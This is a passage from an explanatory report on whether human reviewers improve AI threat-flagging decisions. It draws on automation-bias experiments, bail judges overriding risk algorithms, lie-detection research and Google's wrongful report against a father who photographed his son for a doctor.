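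Misleading web pages may also have supported the wrong answers, which would have made careful people more confident too. Ten extra participants who did the research without seeing any AI answer were right 73 per cent of the time, about the same as the others. Two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, though another two scored only 50 and 58 per cent. The researchers didn't assign these ten at random, and the group is too small to show that seeing the AI's answer held people back.

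Participants in both studies deferred to the AI even though they judged each case before seeing its verdict. Judging first may still have helped them resist it, but neither study can show whether it did, because neither included people who saw the AI's answer first. In the first study, participants' own answers were also little better than guesses, which gave them little reason to stand by them.

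*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. Some changed their rating because the AI drew their attention to something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Judging first at least makes it possible to separate these cases, because a record of the first rating shows what the AI changed.

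### The cost of disagreeing

In most of these experiments, participants who disagreed with the machine faced no consequences beyond the effort it took. Someone reviewing threats who dismisses a flag risks being blamed for a death, so the experiments may understate how often reviewers would accept a flag against their better judgement.

Paying people for correct answers has done little to encourage useful disagreement. In Recchia's first study, a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. In the second, the 39 people in the later of two waves could earn $15 for each correct answer, and their accuracy was still about 75 per cent.

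Accountability has had mixed results too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots used to computerised cockpits in simulated flights. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Those pilots may have been more careful people to begin with, so the result doesn't show that an employer could create the feeling, or that creating it would help.

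Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false message about an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, and afterwards they said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected warning signs that had not been there. A company can't rely on its reviewers' own accounts of what they checked, although it can compare their reasons with the conversation itself.

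### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct outputs from machines. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by several radiology societies, describes "algorithmic aversion" as the opposite of automation bias. The same person can show both. Applying the override formula to the published averages shows how the two errors combine. As before, a is the machine's accuracy, r is the share of its correct outputs that the person changes to incorrect ones, and w is the share of its incorrect outputs that the person corrects.

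| Who was checking | a | r | w | w/r | w/r needed to break even | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the flight simulator | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 0.89 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.64 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.71 |
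| Online participants questioning GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.71 |

The radiologists' rows assume that the published percentages hold for the 40 test mammograms. Some of the students' r probably comes from slips they made while busy with the joystick, rather than from deliberate disagreement.

Only the students and the very experienced radiologists were more accurate than the machine, by about one percentage point. The other three groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every output. Inexperienced radiologists showed both errors most clearly: they corrected only one in five wrong suggestions, and they still misread one in five mammograms when the suggestion was right.

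In Recchia's second study, a list of questions for testing GPT-4's answer made people less willing to move towards the answer when it was right, but no less willing when it was wrong. Experts judged that only about 40 per cent of the questions would have led a layperson in a useful direction, so better questions might have worked better.

People can also follow a machine selectively. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) use the term "selective adherence" for officials' tendency to accept an algorithm's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or something they already believe. A company could easily miss this in its reviewers, because the total number of overrides might look normal. For example, a reviewer might uphold flags on angry teenage boys who write badly and dismiss flags on articulate adults who say they are novelists, making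 more false alarms in the first group and more misses in the second. To detect this, the company would have to show reviewers nearly identical conversations from users who seemed to be different kinds of people, and compare the decisions.

### Expertise

Subject knowledge helped in nearly all of these experiments. In the coding study, people who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern matches the radiologists' results.

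Recchia's team also looked again at a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. The successful participants may mostly have answered the questions they could and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest, without detecting its mistakes. This strategy works only as long as people know things that the machine doesn't.

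A reviewer of flagged conversations would therefore need to know more about the way dangerous people write than the system's judgements reflect. Knowing how the system works would not be enough. Whether anyone has that expertise depends on how well people judge intent themselves.

### From the laboratory to flagged conversations

No one appears to have published an experiment on the people who review flagged chatbot conversations. Results on automation bias come from pilots, radiologists, programmers, students and paid volunteers. A company's reviewers differ from these groups in ways that could make the bias weaker or stronger.

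Trained reviewers who take a threat seriously may be more careful than volunteers. One participant in the coding study said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if the task were serious. Reviewers can also ask colleagues, as OpenAI's staff did over Tumbler Ridge. However, the pilots and radiologists were also professionals, though neither group was dealing with a real emergency or a real patient.

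Intent is also much harder to check than a gauge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* explains that how well people catch a system's errors depends partly on how detectable those errors are. The students could see the correct reading and still followed the wrong advice 65 per cent of the time. A reviewer often has no such reading, only a conversation that could support either conclusion, and the flag may then determine which one they reach.

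Reviewers also get less feedback, because they seldom find out whether a user they reported or dismissed was dangerous. In the coding study, participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after the experimenters showed them their first results. Practice or differences between the tasks may explain some of the gain, but several participants said that learning of a failure made them check more carefully.

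The form of the flag could also affect whether reviewers question it. A reviewer who sees only a score has to work out what is wrong with the conversation, while one who sees a fluent AI-written explanation is given an argument against the user. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the concern that such confident language may increase automation bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

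The biggest uncertainty is whether reviewers are more prone to dismiss true flags or uphold false ones. The flight-simulator aid, the mammogram suggestions and the chatbots were right between 70 and 88 per cent of the time, so people had good reason to trust them. If nearly all the flags in a company's queue are false, reviewers will learn to expect false flags and will be more likely to dismiss the rare true one. If an earlier filter has removed most of the false flags, reviewers will learn to expect true ones and may uphold the false ones that remain. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the share of flags that their reviewers uphold, so outsiders can't tell which kind of queue they have.

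## Do decisions get better when people can overrule the machine?

Since the early 2000s, Virginia's judges have had automated risk scores that they are free to ignore. Courts like these record what the machine recommended, what the person decided and often what happened next. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published such records about their reviewers. In one American city, about nine judges in ten did worse than the bail algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. The court evidence suggests that people improve on a machine when they know something relevant that it doesn't, and thinner evidence from child welfare and medicine suggests the same.

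### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If he waits at home, the court finds out whether he misses a hearing or gets arrested again. If he waits in jail, neither can happen, so nobody finds out whether he needed to be there. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants, and a judge detains 20 of them. The records show only how the other 80 behaved. If the judge detained the 20 because each had threatened a witness, information the algorithm didn't have, they were probably more dangerous than the 80, and the algorithm would have done worse than the records suggest. But the records would look the same if the judge had detained them because of a bad mood, in which case they were probably no different from the rest.

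People also override machines for reasons unrelated to prediction. A judge may expect a 19-year-old to reoffend and still spare him prison because of his age. That override looks like a mistake to anyone who measures only reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions.

Police referrals are also hard to evaluate, because a visit that prevents an attack looks like one that was never needed. A chatbot company could learn more from the users it decides not to refer, but only if it hears about a later crime and connects it to an account.

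### How researchers fill the gap

The crudest method assumes that each detained defendant would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. It therefore doesn't count the benefit of a judge noticing a threat to a witness that the score leaves out.

A better method uses the fact that many courts assign cases to judges by rota. Judges in these courts see similar mixes of defendants, but some release far more people than others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used these differences to estimate what would have happened if judges had followed a bail algorithm. In an invented example, judges who release 80 per cent of defendants with risk scores below some cut-off see misconduct from 14 per cent of those released, and judges who release 90 per cent see it from 15 per cent. Extending that line to a 100 per cent release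 rate gives an estimate of 16 per cent misconduct for an algorithm that releases everyone below the cut-off.

The three economists repeated this for many cut-offs, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

A positive difference means that the judge made worse decisions than the algorithm. Matching the release rates matters because a lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict algorithm, even if the judge is better at telling which defendants are likely to commit it. Without the random assignment of cases, the court's records would have been consistent with anywhere from none to 98 per cent of the judges being worse than the algorithm, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved.

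Researchers can also randomly choose the cases in which judges see the risk score. Let q be the unknown share of defendants who would offend if released, d the share that judges detain, and n the share who go free and offend. The share detained who would have offended is then q − n, so the share detained needlessly is d − (q − n). Random assignment makes q about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. Suppose judges without the score detain 25 per cent and 11 per cent go free and offend, while judges with the score detain 20 per cent and 12 per cent go free and offend. Showing judges the score then leads to four fewer needless detentions per 100 defendants, but one more defendant who goes free and offends.

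A company could run the same trial by showing reviewers the machine's explanation for a random half of flags. The algebra would still work, but attacks by users whose flags were dismissed are so rare, and the company so seldom learns of them, that a trial measuring violence would probably find no difference even if one existed.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm added up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions, and recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges released 54 per cent of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases.

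At the judges' own release rates, these overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The judges released about 31,000 defendants, so roughly 750 more people missed court or were arrested again. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar when the economists counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. Angelova and colleagues still report the 90 and 10 per cent figures in the published version of the paper.

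These judges worked under conditions much like those of a reviewer at a chatbot company. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, and the hearing usually took less than five minutes.

The 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. The two groups seem to differ in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't consider, such as a note that the defendant might harm a witness. To test this, the economists trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions from the algorithm's own inputs. The better judges beat their imitation, so the extra facts were helping them, while the other judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

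The worse judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which says little about risk. In a survey, they also gave far more importance to race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money problems. After one defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, but this did not detectably reduce misconduct. Reviewers at OpenAI may be tempted to react the same way after Tumbler Ridge.

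A company that wanted to give its best reviewers the final say would probably struggle to identify them. The better judges had much the same politics, years of experience and demographic profile as the rest, and the only notable difference was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. That matters for a company inclined to hire former police officers, though predicting missed court dates is a different job from assessing threats. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to show reliably which judges were good, and a chatbot company would have far less evidence about its reviewers.

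### Judges who saw a score at sentencing

In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for nonviolent felony offenders, partly to keep a quarter of them out of jail and prison. A box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment for anyone who scored below a cut-off. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges still followed fewer than half of the tool's recommendations for an alternative punishment.

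Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the tool improved results overall by comparing offenders eligible for a score with ineligible ones, before and after 2002. They counted new felony convictions within three years of sentencing for everyone, including those in prison. This partly avoids the selective labels problem, because it measures the total effect of a court's decisions without estimating what each prisoner would have done outside. Judges had shifted prison time from low scorers to high scorers, but overall imprisonment stayed the same, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

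Part of the reason was that judges often gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high scores. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool scored them as high risk. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that following the tool strictly would have reduced imprisonment but led to longer sentences for the young.

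This is hard to call a failure of human judgement, because the judges were pursuing a goal that the score didn't include and that many people would share. A reviewer who decides not to refer a 15-year-old to the police might be acting on the same principle, but an audit that counted only correct predictions would record an error. Reoffending was also hard for anyone to predict. Even under ideal conditions, the models explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in it.

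### Modest effects in the courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They describe a 2019 review of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Randomised trials are the best design, and the first one in the field covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but their rates of both kinds of error were not statistically different from those of judges who hadn't seen it.

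The trial cannot rule out a small benefit or a small harm. If its two groups were about equal in size, and about 30 per cent of defendants offended, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly four percentage points either way. The 2.4-point loss from overrides in the mid-Atlantic city would fall within that margin.

The review also finds no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, and cites Virginia's declining use of them as evidence. Courts look different from the cockpit and mammogram experiments in this respect. But the bail judges overrode their algorithm thousands of times, and most of them made its results worse.

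An algorithm may not beat the judges everywhere, so whether people should overrule one depends on which one it is. In a 2018 simulation with New York-style bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. That model was more sophisticated than the checklists most courts use. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who analysed the randomised trial in 2025, found that the score's recommendations had more errors than the decisions of judges working alone, mainly because the recommendations were needlessly harsh.

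### When disagreeing has a price

A recommendation can change a decision without giving the judge new information. Kentucky's judges already had risk predictions when the state added explicit bail recommendations. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that the judges' decisions changed although the predictions had not. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without such recommendations and found that a lenient one increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences judges face for certain decisions, since a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the release goes badly.

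Stevenson and Doleac suggest the same mechanism for a second Virginia tool, which could only lengthen the recommended sentences for sex offenders. Sentences fell overall after Virginia introduced it. Many judges told the researchers that releasing someone who then reoffends is worse for a judge than detaining someone who wouldn't have. A low score may have protected judges from blame.

Political pressure can instead make people follow the machine more often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Similarly, if public anger over one missed attack makes reviewers uphold more flags, their judgements may be no more accurate.

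The immigration officers in *Risk Assessment as Policy* were even less inclined to disagree. In June 2017 their detention tool stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention much more often, but officers were only slightly more likely to override it. Their supervisors then cancelled out some of that resistance by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release people. The officers may have agreed with the stricter policy, so this doesn't prove automation bias. But it should worry anyone relying on staff to resist a badly adjusted system. A company's reviewers are employees with managers, as these officers were, and have less independence than a judge.

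### People who could see the right records

The clearest field example of people resisting a machine's mistakes comes from child welfare. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones should be investigated. A tool gave the workers a risk score for each call. It had been miscalculating some of the information about families' past contact with child welfare services, but the workers could look up the correct history in their data system.

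The workers took the scores into account but did not follow them blindly. Because they could overrule the tool, the miscalculated scores had less effect. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, adds that workers used their experience and outside information to send some low-scoring calls for investigation. The calls were real allegations, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people might behave differently with made-up calls in a laboratory.

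The result is limited because the study measured whether workers resisted wrong scores, which is easier to establish than whether each child was better off. The workers could also catch the error because they had access to a correct record. When a classifier mistakes a short story for a plan, no database records what the writer meant.

Medical studies have found something similar, though the evidence is less direct. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions improved the accuracy of radiologists' decisions on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. They also describe a 2021 study of treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification and many doctors did no better than chance. These doctors were overriding written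 guidelines rather than an AI system, but they faced much the same task of deciding when a general rule doesn't fit a particular patient.

Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. If so, some departures from a rule reflect expertise. In hiring, by contrast, a 2018 study found that managers who overrode recommendations more often made worse hires.

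### Experiments with human-AI pairs

Laboratory studies avoid the selective labels problem by using old cases with known outcomes. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked participants to predict how criminal defendants would behave, and showed some participants a risk score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the score alone. The score reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. In another 2019 experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

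Laypeople who read short descriptions of defendants are poor substitutes for judges. Judges know more, but they also see police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner, much of which is irrelevant to risk. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate both what professionals can add and what can mislead them.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many different tasks. Each experiment allowed a comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

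Comparing a person and an AI working together with the AI alone is a demanding test. If people are right 70 per cent of the time, an AI 90 per cent and the pair 85 per cent, the AI has helped the people a great deal, but the pair still counts as a failure because the AI would have done better by itself. A company choosing between automatic referrals and human review should care about this comparison. A society that has already decided that only a person may report someone to the police would care more about whether AI improves that person's decisions.

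The average also covers very different kinds of work. MIT Sloan (2024), Malone's business school, reports that human-AI pairs often fell short on tasks that required a decision but showed promise on creative ones. Reviewing a flag is a decision, so this counts against human review. Pairs also did well where people alone were better than the AI, which could count in favour of review, but only if people judge intent better than the machine.

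The experiments also predate today's strongest models. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. AI systems have since improved at many tasks, so people will be the stronger partner less often, but an average of those older results can't show whether a person or an AI would be better at interpreting a threat.

### Can human oversight excuse a bad tool?

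In 2022, Green used findings like these to criticize a promise governments often make when they adopt algorithms, that an official will review the results and can overrule them. He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight promised, so the promise makes flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can defend an inaccurate system by pointing to the official who checks it, and the seller can say that the system never made the final decision. The official then becomes the moral crumple zone, blamed for a mistake that began with the decision to buy the tool. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people could oversee it as planned.

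The argument is strong against a policy that assumes any official can review an algorithm well, since most of the bail judges made the results worse despite being experienced professionals with complete freedom to disagree. It is weaker against the child welfare office's arrangement, where workers had the correct records and permission to act on them. The bail judges who beat their algorithm are another exception. Angelova and colleagues treat them as proof that skilled people can still add something, while accepting that most judges might do better to follow the recommendation.

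But the child welfare study also supports part of Green's case, because it suggests that effective human review can hide a fault that should be fixed. The workers were protecting families from a tool that was miscalculating its own inputs, and their success could have given the agency a reason not to repair it.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system, and asks whether the person affected by a decision has any room to understand and question it. A chatbot user may not know that a reviewer is reading their conversation, and so can't explain that a massacre in it is a chapter of a novel. The bail defendants did appear by video, although the judge had usually decided already.

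The best reply to Green depends on reviewers having information that the machine lacks. OpenAI's reviewers can read the flagged conversation and the account's history, but so can its automated systems. The police may know about a previous arrest or a registered gun, but they see the case only after the company has decided to refer it. Giving reviewers the user's public posts from other websites would bring them closer to the call workers' position, but the company would then be investigating its customers.

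## How well do people judge intent themselves?

A reviewer with no outside information can improve on the AI's judgement only by understanding the same conversation better. OpenAI assumes that its reviewers do, since it justifies human review by saying that automated systems miss nuance.

Critics can argue that people also misjudge intent, so giving them the last word adds their errors to the machine's. A reviewer decides every case in the queue, so one who judges intent poorly will overturn some correct flags as well as false ones. If reviewers are close to guessing, a company would do better to act on its most reliable flags and ignore the rest. The strength of this argument depends on how poorly people judge intent, and researchers have measured several skills close to the one a reviewer needs.

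### Telling lies from truths

When a user says that a massacre is part of a novel, the reviewer has to decide whether to believe it. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on this kind of decision. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) describes a typical one, in which college students tell the truth or lie about, for example, their attitudes or an event they have seen. Other people watch recordings of them and judge who is lying.

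*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths, so they leaned towards believing people.

If every user in the earlier queue of 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones gave an innocent explanation, only the 95 correctly flagged users would be lying. A reviewer with the average judge's skill would believe about 50 of those 95 and disbelieve about 3,900 of the harmless users. Only 1.1 per cent of the flags the reviewer upheld would be correct, compared with 0.9 per cent in the original queue. In a queue where 90 per cent of flags are correct, the same reviewer would reduce the share of cases judged correctly from 90 to 48 per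 cent.

A company can't easily solve this by hiring gifted lie detectors. Science News' *Lie defectives* covers Bond and DePaulo's analysis of individual judges, whose scores clustered around 54 per cent. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. The best individual scored about 75 per cent, no higher than the best score that guessing would have produced.

People may do so badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs to find. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* tested both explanations in four meta-analyses and found, among other things, that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. Training could correct a false belief like that, but it couldn't make liars give more signs. A reviewer of typed messages has even fewer signs to work with, since there is no voice or face and liars can take as long as they like over the wording.

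The 54 per cent figure is a pessimistic guide to reviewers' accuracy. The judges in these experiments decided in real time about strangers, whereas a reviewer can reread a conversation and look for earlier messages that contradict the user's story. Many flagged users also offer no innocent explanation. The Florida woman, for example, stated her threat openly. The figure applies most directly when a user offers a cover story and nothing else on the account contradicts it.

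### Predicting what someone will do

People may not act on an intent they sincerely state, and research on suicide illustrates how hard it is to predict whether they will. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research, with 3,428 estimates of how well a characteristic predicted later suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and no broad category of risk factor did much better. In a plain-language account, Franklin and Ribeiro list psychosis, earlier self-injury and hopelessness among the characteristics that predict only a little better than guessing.

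The study tested risk factors, not the judgement of a clinician talking to a patient. A message saying that the user has bought pills and written a note is far more specific evidence than a history of hopelessness. But a reviewer who sees only a general pattern of dark talk has evidence much closer to the risk factors, and a rare event remains unlikely even when a weak sign is present. If one user in 10,000 will attack someone, and a sign is twice as common among attackers as among everyone else, about two in 10,000 users with the sign will attack.

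Schools, employers and police forces use threat assessment teams to investigate people who may become violent. A team may include a psychologist, a police officer and somebody from the person's school or workplace. It talks to the person and to people who know them, finds out whether they can get a weapon, and looks for warning signs such as fixation on a grievance, preparation for an attack, or telling a third party about a plan. A structured guide lists the signs so that assessors consider all of them, though many guides leave assessors to weigh the signs by judgement instead of adding up points. The team tries to work out whether the person is moving towards an attack, not just whether they have made a threat, because many people who make threats never attack anyone and some attackers never threaten their victims.

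Researchers check such guides by giving several trained assessors the same case and comparing their ratings. Agreement has generally been good for established guides such as the HCR-20, which clinicians use to assess the risk of violence by patients and offenders. However, those assessors usually have a detailed file covering years of someone's life, so their ratings are poor evidence of how well people would agree about a chat log. Two assessors can also agree that a man is fixated on his former employer and both be wrong about what he will do next. The guides are moderately good at sorting people into higher and lower risk, but attacks such as school shootings are so rare that most people rated as higher risk will never commit one.

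OpenAI's "structured criteria" and its use of behavioural experts resemble this method. But a threat assessment team gets much of its evidence from interviews and records and uses the criteria only to help organise it, while OpenAI's reviewers apply their criteria mainly to what the user typed.

### Agreeing on what a request means

If people's words made their intent plain, two careful readers would usually agree on it. How often readers agree therefore sets a rough upper limit on how reliable one reviewer's reading can be.

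*Let Them Down Easy!* recruited 672 people online to label 280 queries, each paired with one harmless and one harmful motive. For example, a person asking how to light a fire without matches was either preparing for a camping trip or hoping to destroy evidence of a crime. Six people labelled each pairing as benign, malicious or ambiguous, and the study kept only queries on which at least five of the six agreed, which left 45. The share kept doesn't measure agreement alone, because a query had to work with both motives and a language model had also screened the pairings. But the annotators were given the motive in writing, which a reviewer never has.

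People agree less about intent than about facts. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026), pairs of annotators judged news articles. Before discussion, they agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether an article was credible and 65 per cent of the time on the malicious intent behind it. Part of the gap arises because an article could have several intent labels, which makes a complete match harder. Agreement rose above 95 per cent after a supervisor went through the articles again and the team settled its differences, but that doesn't show that the agreed labels were right.

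For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students judged whether anyone in a conversation was manipulating someone else. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.43, below the 0.55 that Ferrao and colleagues found for difficult chatbot prompts. The students found feigned innocence among the hardest tactics to recognise, and a reviewer should expect it from a dangerous user who knows about the reviewers.

Disagreement is often milder than these figures suggest. Ferrao and colleagues found that annotators using a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful usually differed by one step, on the same side of the line between safe and harmful. A reviewer who thinks a user is probably harmless and one who is sure of it would both dismiss the flag. The OpenAI employees who read the Tumbler Ridge conversations disagreed more widely.

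### People and language models on the same task

Ferrao and colleagues also had a language model and two people, one of them an expert in the field, judge whether each of 100 AI-written descriptions of what a user wanted was faithful enough to keep. The two people agreed on 80 descriptions, and the expert and the model agreed on 74. With only 100 cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

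A larger comparison had the opposite result. Berlin and Swanda (2026), who work on AI security at the technology company Cisco, describe it in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They wrote a very detailed definition of each category of harm, running to more than 300 lines for harassment, and gave the same documents to human annotators and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both groups labelled 392 conversations from a safety test, marking the user's intent separately from any harmful content. For non-violent crime, three people did not all agree on intent in about 118 conversations, compared with about 33 for three models. The gap was much smaller for harassment (17 conversations for people and 15 for models) and hate speech (nine and five).

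Berlin and Swanda then examined all 91 cases in which the annotators' majority judgement about intent differed from the models'. Some annotators had put a conversation into one category and missed others that also applied. Others had reacted to alarming words without applying the written rules, for instance by flagging death threats with no identifiable target.

The second habit counts as an error under Cisco's definition of harassment, but it could help in a review of possible attackers, since OpenAI now accepts that a dangerous user may never mention a target. The result shows that models follow a long rulebook more consistently than people do, which is useful when the rulebook is right. But consistent labels can still be wrong about what a user meant, and nobody checked them by asking the users.

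Tests of lie detection have correct answers. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive with advice from either an accurate AI model or a weak one. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The accurate model scored 0.90 alone, but people using its advice scored only 0.76. The weak model scored 0.54 alone and people using its advice scored 0.57, a difference that could be chance. People did much better with the accurate model's advice than with the weak model's, but they did not clearly outperform either model.

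According to the paper's title, participants typically erred by rejecting the model's confident, correct accusations. If reviewers did the same, they would dismiss some of the model's best flags because they were reluctant to think someone had bad intentions.

The review *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) notes that language-analysis tools sometimes beat human judges at detecting deception, but rarely by enough to make researchers give up on people. One study it cites found accuracy of nearly 80 per cent on statements from real trials, but only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), researchers tested language models on seven collections of texts and found a bias towards calling the texts truthful. They suspect that the models judge whether a statement is plausible instead of considering its author's intent.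 Larger models were not notably more accurate, though the largest tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, are now well out of date.

### The father whom Google reported

In February 2021 a San Francisco father, whom The New York Times calls Mark in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), photographed his son's swollen genitals to track the problem. His wife then called an advice nurse, who asked for pictures the doctor could see before a video appointment. Mark's Android phone copied his photographs to Google's servers, where an AI tool for detecting new images of child sexual abuse flagged them. A Google moderator would then have checked that the photographs met the legal definition of abuse material. Two days after Mark took them, Google disabled his account. It also reported him to the national clearinghouse for such images, as American law requires once a company makes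 that finding, and the police opened an investigation.

Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, told the newspaper medical photographs don't meet the definition, because the parent takes them for nonsexual reasons. The reviewer therefore had to judge why somebody had taken the picture, which the picture itself didn't show. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions. Its head of child safety operations said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness. PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid* adds that Google's reviewers are not doctors, and that medical experts don't look at every case.

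Reviewers then searched the rest of Mark's account and found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Google also considered problematic. Mark no longer had access to the video, but he thought it probably showed a morning with his wife and son. The additional material made the reviewers more confident in a false conclusion, much as research made Recchia's participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

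Lack of context explains the original mistake better than it explains Google's later refusals. Mark described the infection when he appealed, but Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason. The police obtained his searches, messages, location history and photographs from Google and concluded that no crime had occurred. He appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again. The company later said it stood by its decision.

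Google flagged another father, in Houston, the day after Mark's trouble began, also over photographs for a paediatrician. A detective cleared him quickly after seeing his messages with the doctor. Neither man ever got his account back, according to Pixel Envy's blog post *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*, which includes an update from the newspaper's reporter. In a later case the NZ Herald describes, Google's agents rejected a mother's repeated appeals over a video, even if it was "a child's oblivious act".

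Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child sexual abuse material in 2021, so a few known mistakes can't show how often its reviewers are wrong. People whose accounts were wrongly disabled also have good reason to keep quiet, so the true number of mistakes is hard to guess.

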